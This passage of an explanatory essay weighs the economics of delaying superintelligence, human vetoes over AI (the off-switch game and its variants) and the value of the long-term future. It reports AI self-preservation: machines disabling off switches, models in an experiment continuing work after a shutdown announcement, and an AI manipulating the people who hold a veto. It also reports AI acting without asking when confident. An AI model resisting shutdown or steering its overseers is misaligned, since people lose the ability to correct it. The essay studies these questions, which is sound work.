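The person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, determines which of these effects is stronger. If it is above 1, the prospect of better information makes them save less. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that such reversals are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. In their simulations, which separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption, the reversal appeared only when people were reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another, whatever their attitude to risk.

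Building the first superintelligence is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the theory supports waiting if there is something to learn. How fast to improve existing AI, however, is a matter of degree, so a society that expected much better safety methods in a few years could, in principle, have reason to use up more of its safety margin now. Whether it would have such a reason depends on preferences that nobody has measured for this kind of risk.

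Sometimes acting and waiting both have effects that cannot be undone. The economists Charles Kolstad, in 1996, and Pindyck, in later work, studied this problem in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before all the facts are known. But if a power station closes early, its owners cannot recover the money they spent on it, so there is also a reason to wait.

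The irreversible loss from delaying superintelligence is the deaths that occur in the meantime, which the 5 in the example has to include. The rule already treats both the 5 and the 100 as permanent losses, so pointing out that death is permanent doesn't change the result, though it may persuade someone that 5 is far too low. If the loss from delay were above about 11, building now would be better even with a perfect test.

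Finally, development may be the only way to get the information. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California, whereas biologists can study the medical uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Dependent learning is an argument for some development. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that it can make the irreversibility effect disappear, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

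Learning may require only a little development. An exploratory well, for example, is much smaller than an oil field. Fisher and Hanemann observe that if the early steps provide the most information, the best plan may be to develop a little and look at the results. For AI, this would mean building somewhat more capable systems and studying each one before going further. Such a pilot could itself be dangerous. Suppose that the pilot causes the ruin in one out of five ruinous cases and exposes the danger in time in the other four. The test then catches 80% of ruinous cases, which is still well above 45%, provided that the pilot resembles the eventual system closely enough.

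### Acemoglu and Lensman: adopt gradually

Two economic models apply this reasoning to AI and reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman present the more cautious model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), where they ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful.

The model economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A disaster may one day strike, after which the new technology does damage in every sector that uses it. The more capable the technology has become by then, the greater the damage. Some sectors will be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

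People in this model learn simply by living through another year. If a disaster is on its way, it has a constant hazard rate, λ, so every quiet year makes it a little less likely that one is coming at all. When people put that probability at μ, it falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch to the new technology once

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

where η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss covers all the years after the disaster, with later years discounted. This is much the same rule as in the worked example. On one side is what people give up by waiting, and on the other is the chance of a permanent mistake multiplied by its size.

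Acemoglu and Lensman then assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. People start with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming, and if it is, they expect it to take 20 years to arrive. In a disaster, half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times what the technology produces there. The 20% belief falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40. On the best path, adoption starts slowly and speeds up later, reaching every sector in about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

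Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if it could do large damage. One reason is that the potential damage also grows faster. The other is that when growth is high, so much of the total value lies in the distant future that a few years of delay lose very little compared with a permanent mistake. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

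The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on a modest assumption about benefits. Both technologies start out equally good, so switching gains nothing at first. At the lower growth rate, the new technology is only about 13% better after 20 years, and the first sector switches after about 18. If the new technology were vastly better from the beginning, the same formula implies that 70% of sectors would switch immediately at the lower growth rate, but still only 10% at the higher one. The general lesson about gradual adoption would still hold, but the timetable would be different. The model also requires growth to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, here 4% a year. Many growth forecasts for superintelligence are far above that.

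Without regulation, firms in the model adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. Either policy would help if the danger grew with the number of sectors that use AI. But a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence might need only one system in one laboratory, in which case slower adoption of AI by banks and schools would make little difference.

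### Gans: learn by using it

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the new technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity, and mention that early adoption might increase either the risk or how much people learn. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

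In Gans's model, society chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. AI brings a known benefit but may do harm that outweighs it. If AI is harmful, the chance that people notice in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, a harm of 4, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If people learn nothing from using AI, it is worth using when the chance of harm is below 25%. If they learn through use whether it is harmful, and can give it up if it is, full use in the first period is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm. At 35%, for example, people should expect a loss from using AI in the first period, but what they learn is worth more than that loss.

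If people cannot give AI up after adopting it, the chance to learn from using it can justify either less initial use or more, depending on the chance of harm. At a 20% chance, people who learned nothing from use would adopt AI everywhere, while those who learn should start with about 69% of the economy so that they are not completely committed if the news is bad. At 26%, people who learned nothing would not use AI at all, while those who learn should try it in about 47% of the economy.

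Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which people can discover the harm without using AI in the real world. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best level of use in the first period. An optimist here thinks the expected benefit of AI exceeds the expected harm, and a pessimist thinks the opposite.

| How people learn | If they can give AI up later | If they cannot |
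|---|---|---|
| Through use | Use more | Optimists use less; pessimists use more, unless they are very pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists use less; pessimists do not change |

The argument for delay therefore appears only in the right-hand column, and it applies only to people who would otherwise have gone ahead. Gans reaches the same general conclusion in the version published in 2025, that whether delay is best or worst depends on how people learn.

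Which kind of learning is more realistic depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to judge without real use. That seems right, because these harms depend on how millions of people react. Researchers can more easily test in a laboratory whether an AI will help to make a weapon or try to copy itself. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study an approach between the two, regulation with a kind of beta testing. Gans notes that this testing produces evidence without actual adoption.

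Gans's newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms "when it is still possible to limit their damage". This condition is hard to meet for superintelligence. The benefit of learning through use comes in the second period, when people act on what they found in the first. They cannot do this if the harm is extinction or a permanent loss of control. Even if people can still back out, a full trial with a harm of 100 instead of 4 is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 2%.

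So Gans's argument is a good reason to use today's AI widely and watch what happens, but it is a poor reason to build a superintelligence to see whether it is safe. It could support building the next, slightly stronger system if people could still shut that system down and if its faults resembled those of a superintelligence. Each step would then provide information, as an exploratory well does. But an AI that behaved well only while it was weak would pass every trial, so *s* would be close to zero for the cases that matter most.

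Economists are still working on both models, and *Technology Speed Limits*, a theory paper from June 2026, cites both. A regulator may have to act before anyone settles how learning works, so Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for rules that give the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process turns out to be. They found that a simple combination of a fixed tax on risky research and development and a hard limit on how much developers may experiment can provide this guarantee.

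## When a human veto is worth keeping

A capable AI faces a smaller version of the choice between building now and waiting whenever it is about to do something irreversible. It can act at once or first give a person the chance to stop it. A human veto takes time and blocks some good plans, because people make mistakes. Whether it is worth keeping depends on how often the AI and the person are wrong, and on how bad each kind of mistake is.

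### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this choice with one machine and one person. The machine aims at whatever is best for the person but is unsure how good its plan, worth *U* to them, would be. It has three options:

- Act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. The person gets *U*.
- Switch itself off. The person gets 0.
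- Propose the plan and defer. The person gets *U* if they allow the plan and 0 if they switch the machine off.

The person knows *U*. If they are rational, they allow the plan when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so deferring always yields the larger of *U* and 0. That amount is never less than *U*, so on average deferring is at least as good as acting. It is never less than 0 either, so deferring is at least as good as stopping. In symbols:

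E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

If the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad, deferring to the person is strictly better than deciding alone. The difference in expected value is a quasi-option value, where the information comes from the person's answer instead of a test.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and stopping is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person stops the plan whenever it is harmful. Even if the machine were 99% sure the plan was good, deferring would be worth 9.9 and acting only 9.7.

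A machine like this has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even if nobody has programmed it to. That reason disappears if the person's choice doesn't depend on *U*, a case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to lightning striking the switch. The value of deferring is then a weighted average of the values of acting and stopping, so it can't exceed the better of the two.

### How often the person can be wrong

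Real people's judgement is neither perfect nor as random as lightning. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

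If *e* is below one third, this is more than the 4 from acting. If a veto is final, a machine of this kind should not defer to someone who is wrong more than half the time, however uncertain the machine is.

If the machine improves until only 2% of its plans are harmful, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so deferring is better only if the person errs less than about 4% of the time. The person judges plans as well as before, but for every harmful plan there are now 49 good ones they might wrongly block.

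So far a mistaken veto has meant losing the plan for good. Suppose instead that people can revisit their decision, and that a mistaken veto costs only a delay worth 1. Deferring is then worth 9.8 − 1.38*e*, and the limit rises to about 29%. In general, deferring is better than acting when

*e* / (1 − *e*) < (*p* × *L*) / ((1 − *p*) × *d*)

where *p* is the chance that the plan is harmful, *L* the size of the harm and *d* the cost of a mistaken veto.

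| Chance of harm | Size of harm | Cost of a mistaken veto | Highest error rate at which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 10 (the plan is lost) | 33% |
| 2% | 20 | 10 (the plan is lost) | 4% |
| 2% | 20 | 5 (a costly delay) | 7.5% |
| 2% | 20 | 1 (a cheap delay) | 29% |
| 2% | 200 | 10 (the plan is lost) | 29% |

The gap between 4% and 29% reflects the asymmetry between lost control and postponed abundance. People who wrongly approve an irreversible plan suffer all of the harm, while people who wrongly refuse a good plan can approve it later. A veto can be useful even when the person is wrong far more often than the machine, because it turns some permanent mistakes into temporary ones.

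A loss of 1 would be too low if the plan were a cure and patients died while a committee reconsidered it. With a loss of 5, the limit is only 7.5%.

The 29% also assumes that people get the answer right when they reconsider. If the second decision is final and just as unreliable as the first, harmful plans also get a second chance at approval, and the limit falls to about 14%. An AI that could keep resubmitting a plan until somebody said yes would eventually get almost anything approved. Reconsidering helps most when people have learned something in the meantime.

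When the possible harm is very large, the alternative to a veto is to keep the machine switched off. With a 2% chance of losing 2,000, acting is worth about −30 and stopping is worth 0. Deferring to a person is better than stopping only if the person errs less than about 20% of the time. Reducing the harm from mistaken vetoes raises this limit only to 24%, because the main danger here is that the person wrongly approves the plan. If nobody can judge such a plan reliably, asking for approval is worse than refusing outright.

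Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which would favour keeping a veto on the most dangerous plans. This assumption is reasonable when the person is choosing a hotel, but less so when only the AI can see a plan's dangers.

### When the machine knows more

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model a person and a machine that each have information the other lacks. In one example, the person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the machine can see which of the two its code was written for. If the machine always asks before running the code, the pair's expected payoff is at most 1. If it runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, their expected payoff is 7/4. At worst,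 the old-system code leaves the files where they are, while the new-system code might crash the computer. Even a machine helping a perfectly rational person should therefore sometimes act without asking.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side has all the information the other has, it can make all the decisions without any loss. A human veto over a superintelligence that had all the information people have would then be unnecessary, provided that it shared their goals, as the proof assumes. But people want a veto mainly in case its goals differ from theirs.

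If the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the person can make the decision. A partial warning helps only if the person believes it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. Grabbing the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, which averages +49 at the operator's odds, so the operator would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the load falls. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has seen a danger, the operator stops it when it asks.

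More advice from AI can also make people's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. A doctor, for example, might count a test result twice, once directly and once through an AI that has already taken it into account. If AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone eventually makes better decisions than people with AI. This is a serious argument against keeping a person in charge of routine decisions, but a weaker one against a veto, because the people in the model make the whole decision, while someone with a veto only has to catch harmful plans and may be able to reconsider a refusal.

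Nobody could review everything an AI does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is, and relaxing it as an AI proves reliable. This fits the thresholds above, but a good record on reversible actions may be weak evidence of how an AI will handle irreversible ones.

An AI might also learn when to ask for help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high rewards forever, another leads to low rewards forever, and the AI cannot tell which is which without asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an AI must either keep consulting a mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

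There is an exception if the AI can learn how the mentor decides and apply this to similar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that such an AI can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, using a method that asks in unfamiliar situations. That seems well suited to an AI surgeon working with an experienced doctor. But a superintelligence might propose something nobody has ever done, and its mentor might not know how to answer.

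### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the machine defers because it learns something from the person's answer. It can also learn by watching people, reading what they write and studying their past choices. Eventually it may learn all it can and then no longer gain by deferring, a problem called "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it as a dispute between two AI safety organisations, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Russell co-created the off-switch game.

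The problem can arise even before the machine has finished learning, because a machine that expects to know better later has a reason to avoid being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act. Once the machine is certain that a plan is good, *p* is zero and so is the error rate it will tolerate. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the person is fallible, the machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

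Defenders of the approach can reply that a machine that has correctly learned what is good for people does no harm by ignoring a mistaken veto, at least if self-government has no value in itself. The danger is a machine that is wrong about what is good for people but highly confident. More evidence will not correct the error if the machine's initial assumptions rule out the truth.

In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), programmers have a 10% chance of making a sign error in the machine's goal, and in half of those cases its preferred plan has a value of −50 for people. The machine doesn't know about the error, so it ignores an order to shut down. These cases lower the expected value by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so people would do better not to use the machine.

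Hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown order raises the expected value to 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid situations in which people can give the order. Rewarding it generously for shutting down doesn't work either, because it then shuts down even when nothing is wrong. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough for engineers to verify, and should work even if the rest of the system is full of mistakes. The machine must also have no reason to remove the mechanism.

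A machine can stop deferring to humans without any programming error. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an AI assistant is 90% sure that its owner would like a certain hotel. Booking it is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the answer is reliable. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking. People mishear, lie and deceive themselves, so the chance could easily be higher than that. Whether the assistant asks depends on its prior beliefs about what people want, which may be as hard to get right as its goal. Neth worries that an equally confident AI might, without asking, carry out a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky orange forever.

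The machine and the people overseeing it can therefore disagree about the value of a veto. Suppose the machine puts the chance of harm at 2%, people who have studied the machine put it at 20%, and the person with the veto errs 10% of the time. By the machine's estimate, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring about 8.8, so it acts. By the people's estimate, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.8. The veto is most valuable when the machine is overconfident, which is also when the machine has least reason to respect it. But if a mistaken veto loses only 1, the machine's estimate for deferring rises to about 9.7, and both sides favor deferring. Making refusals easy to revisit gives an overconfident machine less reason to resist, but it doesn't help with a machine that is certain no harm will occur.

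Several proposals from 2025 do not rely on the machine's uncertainty about what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference a separate priority that outranks the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* alters a goal so that an AI pursuing it shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause the order. This method can start from any goal, whereas the off-switch result works only for an AI that already tries to do what is good for people. In *The Oversight Game*, an AI learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask. These designs address whether the machine will obey, but they do not improve the decisions of the person it obeys. Developers would also have to train the intended priorities into a real system and check that the training had worked.

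In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that it is so hard to make an AI obey in an emergency. Thorstad argues that an urgent order to shut down is strong evidence that something terrible is about to happen, and that even an imperfectly aligned AI might care enough about people to take notice. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. The three most capable models kept working 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

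The results suggest that some of the resistance came from confusion about instructions. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the task involved no serious harm. Thorstad also warns that some ways of making AI easier to shut down carry a high "safety tax". One method trains an AI to give no weight to how long it runs, so the AI may pass up a much better result that takes longer.

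### Overseers who can be manipulated or who disagree

An AI that can persuade people never to use its off switch does not have to disable it. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a well-intentioned AI might do this. An AI that cares about people's welfare has a reason not to harm them, but if it treats its goal as settled, it also has a reason to make a veto less likely. It could do so by influencing the few people who hold a veto, without making anyone much worse off. The argument does not apply to an AI that expects human oversight to correct its mistakes, and it is disputed how many AIs would treat their goals as settled.

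Manipulation makes people approve harmful plans more often. If they approve everything, deferring to them is worth exactly as much as acting without asking, and the veto only gives false reassurance. More reviewers can help if they make their mistakes independently. If three people each err 10% of the time, a majority of them errs only 2.8% of the time, which is within the 4% limit. But if all three rely on the AI's own account of its plan, they may make the same mistakes, which would keep the majority's error rate close to 10%.

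People may also disagree without anyone being mistaken. A plan worth +10 to most people and −20 to the rest has no single *U*, so the off-switch game cannot determine whether to stop it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems about voting apply to a machine serving many people with different interests, so people may have a reason to misrepresent what they want. One of these, Gibbard's theorem, concerns choices among three or more options. It does not apply to a single yes-or-no vote on a plan, where nobody gains by voting against the option they prefer. The problem returns when people must choose among several plans, or decide what to do after a veto.

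In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a way around the theorem. In their model, people first work for themselves, and the machine infers from their work what they want. If people earn a large enough share of the total rewards this way, they would lose too much by misleading the machine, so they reveal their preferences honestly. This guarantee would no longer hold if AI did nearly all the work.

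## What extinction or replacement by successors would cost

Tests, pauses and vetoes all take time. On an impersonal view, which counts the good lives of possible future people, delay means fewer such lives, because stars burn up their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could have lived on the energy wasted while humanity stays on Earth.

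The estimate starts with the roughly 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy. Bostrom first supposes that each star powers a computer running simulated human minds. Such a computer might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. A more cautious version instead assumes that each star supports ten billion biological humans.

| | Simulated people | Biological people |
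|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | more than 10¹³ |

A life lasts about a century, so the number of lives lost per century equals the number of people alive at once. Dividing that by the roughly three billion seconds in a century gives the bottom row, with some rounding. Even by the cautious estimate, the loss is more than ten trillion lives per second.

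Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses only a few years of the future while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Such a catastrophe would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would, by his calculation, be worth a delay of over ten million years.

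To see where that figure comes from, suppose the future would last a billion years, each as good as the next. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value, and lowering the risk by one percentage point would gain at least as much. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than that.

But a ten-year delay in which nobody learned anything would lose 10²² biological lives for no benefit. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up however many there are, and that a life in a million years counts for about as much as one today.

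The argument supports delaying superintelligence but weighs strongly against banning it permanently, because if humanity never left Earth, almost as much would be lost as if it died out. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants scientists to have the time they need to make superintelligence safe but thinks that banning it forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Their preference is therefore hard to defend by counting future lives, unless losing control would prevent those lives too.

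### Which future lives count, and for how much

On a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist anyway. Bostrom estimates that it would cut an average of about 40 years from each life, or about 330 billion years in total for today's 8.3 billion people. That loss is huge, but it is of roughly the same order as the losses from poverty and disease, so preventing it no longer outranks every other goal.

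Speed also matters more on this view, because some people alive today might live to enjoy the distant benefits, perhaps for billions of years, if the technology arrives before they die. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. He left the balance between speed and safety open in 2003 and returned to it in a 2026 paper.

People may also doubt that value adds up in the way the argument requires. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, observes that an ordinary person probably doesn't value living for a billion years a million times more than living for a hundred. Someone who thinks about humanity's future in the same way will still want it to be long, but won't give up everything else for a slightly better chance of it.

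Discounting changes the result more abruptly. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, postponing the whole future by ten years loses 9.6% of its value, however large that future is. To be worthwhile, waiting would then have to raise the chance of success from 80% to more than 88%, whereas by Bostrom's arithmetic almost no improvement would be needed. But at the same rate, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/23,000 of a life today, and many philosophers see no reason why a date should matter that much. A discount for the chance that people will not survive to see the future is easier to defend.

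Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much that possibility matters. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and in every century there is the same risk, *r*, of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand.

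Suppose people halve the risk for this century alone, from 20% to 10%. They become 10 percentage points more likely to survive and gain this century plus the four expected to follow, so the reduction is worth 0.1 × 5, or half a century. Halving a 2% risk is also worth half a century, because it adds only one percentage point to the chance of survival but protects an expected 50 centuries. Removing this century's risk altogether would never be worth more than one century, because the danger returns in the next. When the risk is 20%, reducing it by one percentage point is worth about five years of human existence, compared with Bostrom's ten million.

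People who think existential risk is very high usually also think reducing it is overwhelmingly important, but in this model those beliefs are in tension. Thorstad finds the same tension when later centuries are better than earlier ones. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 centuries when the risk is 0.2%, but less than five when it is 20%.

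The best reply is that the danger is temporary. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, people now have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom or the defences to prevent it. If they survive this period, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calculates what a cut in this century's risk from 20% to 18% would then be worth, in centuries of human existence:

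| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period must therefore be short and the later risk tiny. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The person at risk for a weekend has good reason to spend heavily on safety, while the person at risk for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

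Pablo quotes Carl Shulman's view in *Time of perils*, an online encyclopaedia entry, that the danger will last only a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. Thorstad replies to such arguments that most of the risk comes from people's own inventions, and that better technology may add to it. Settling Mars would help against an asteroid, but a few colonists would hardly hinder an AI that had taken over the Earth. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, since they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction think it comes from new technology.

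Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. This may be the most likely way for the risk to fall to 0.01% and stay there. But such a power would have to be extremely durable, and unless people could direct it, they would have given up control over the future in exchange for safety.

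A one-in-ten chance of the most favourable case in the table is still worth 16 centuries, so nobody has to be certain that the time of perils will end. Even if Thorstad is right, his model does not make waiting a bad idea. The next table shows what a ten-year delay would have to achieve if building now had an 80% chance of success, counting only the value of the world afterwards.

| Assumption about the future | Value lost by waiting ten years | Chance of success needed after waiting |
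|---|---|---|
| It lasts a billion years, without discounting | 0.000001% | Barely above 80% |
| The risk of extinction stays at 20% per century forever | 2.2% | 81.8% |
| Each year counts for 1% less than the last | 9.6% | 88.5% |

An improvement from 80% to 95% passes easily in every row. Thorstad's argument weakens the case for a useful ten-year wait less than it weakens the claim that existential risk should displace concern for poverty, illness and injustice.

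### People who would welcome successors

Bostrom's larger estimate consists entirely of simulated people, and his definition of an existential catastrophe refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species. If humans died out but AI systems or posthuman beings went on to fill the galaxy with good lives, there might be no loss by this count. Some people have concluded that humanity should welcome such successors.

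In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) predicts machines that reason like humans by about 2040 and calls them, from one point of view, a "worthy successor". People would live on Earth in a long, comfortable retirement funded by taxes on robot industries, and only humans would vote. He doesn't want the machines to kill anyone. Beyond Earth, superintelligence would grow without limit. A synopsis of his later book *Robot* at the bookseller Blackwell's quotes him describing intelligent machines as "children of our minds", which we should want to outdistance us.

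Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, thinks that succession is inevitable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues for this in four steps:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
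4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans, and asks people to be proud of it. Until now, he says, living things have copied themselves without understanding how they work, but designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He ranks this change with the formation of stars and the beginning of life as a great stage in the history of the universe. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he has called the outcome an "unalloyed good".

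Patel accepts all four steps but does not share Sutton's pride. He points out that future Nazis would also be our descendants, and nobody would want to hand power to them. He also compares Sutton's openness to change with supporting a revolution in tsarist Russia without asking what would follow. These are good replies. Even if succession is certain to happen eventually, people can still influence when it happens and what the successors are like, and the four steps give no reason to hasten it.

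Elon Musk brought the idea to a much larger audience on 5 October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main software. Musk had earlier used the image as a warning, and Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a 2014 post in which he hoped that people were not just a boot loader.

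Torres reports that many readers took the new post to mean that AI should replace humanity, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying. Musk may have meant something milder. In an interview released on 1 December and translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that people may turn out to be a bootloader but that he remains on "team human". He hopes a superintelligence would look after people. He also recalls quarrelling with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for worrying that AI might get out of control.

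Torres objects that practically none of the 8.3 billion people alive want AI or digital posthumans to take over. Torres cites no survey, but the demand for consent doesn't depend on the exact number. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary. Replacing all of humanity could be voluntary only if everyone agreed, which won't happen.

### Conscious, happy, and not us

Whether successors would make up for the loss of humanity depends first on whether they would be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. Bostrom's estimate assumes that simulated people would have experiences like ours. This is more plausible for a detailed copy of a human brain than for an AI built in some other way. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and calls it a "Disneyland without children".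 Adding up the good lives in such a society would give a total of zero.

Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. If people let unconscious successors replace them, the mistake would be permanent, and nobody would be left to notice it. The lack of a test is therefore an unusually good reason to wait for evidence. People who keep control can create conscious AI later, after they have learned how to recognise it.

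Conscious successors might also suffer. They could inherit goals they can never satisfy, or live under the command of other AI systems that treat them as tools. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Moravec saw no such problem in 1993, because he thought engineers could build robots to enjoy their servitude. If Sutton is right, people owe conscious machines decent treatment and perhaps some freedom. But it does not follow that people owe them the planet, just as parents' duties to their children do not include dying to make room for them.

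Suppose the successors are conscious and have wonderful lives. Sutton says that people can choose whether to see them as offspring or as strangers, but that choice makes no difference on an impersonal view that adds up welfare. If simulated people can outnumber biological ones by 10¹⁵ to one, as in Bostrom's two estimates, even a very small chance that they would be conscious and happy could outweigh the whole biological future. This comparison favours a large digital population but not the replacement of humans, because humans who controlled a superintelligence could create simulated people too.

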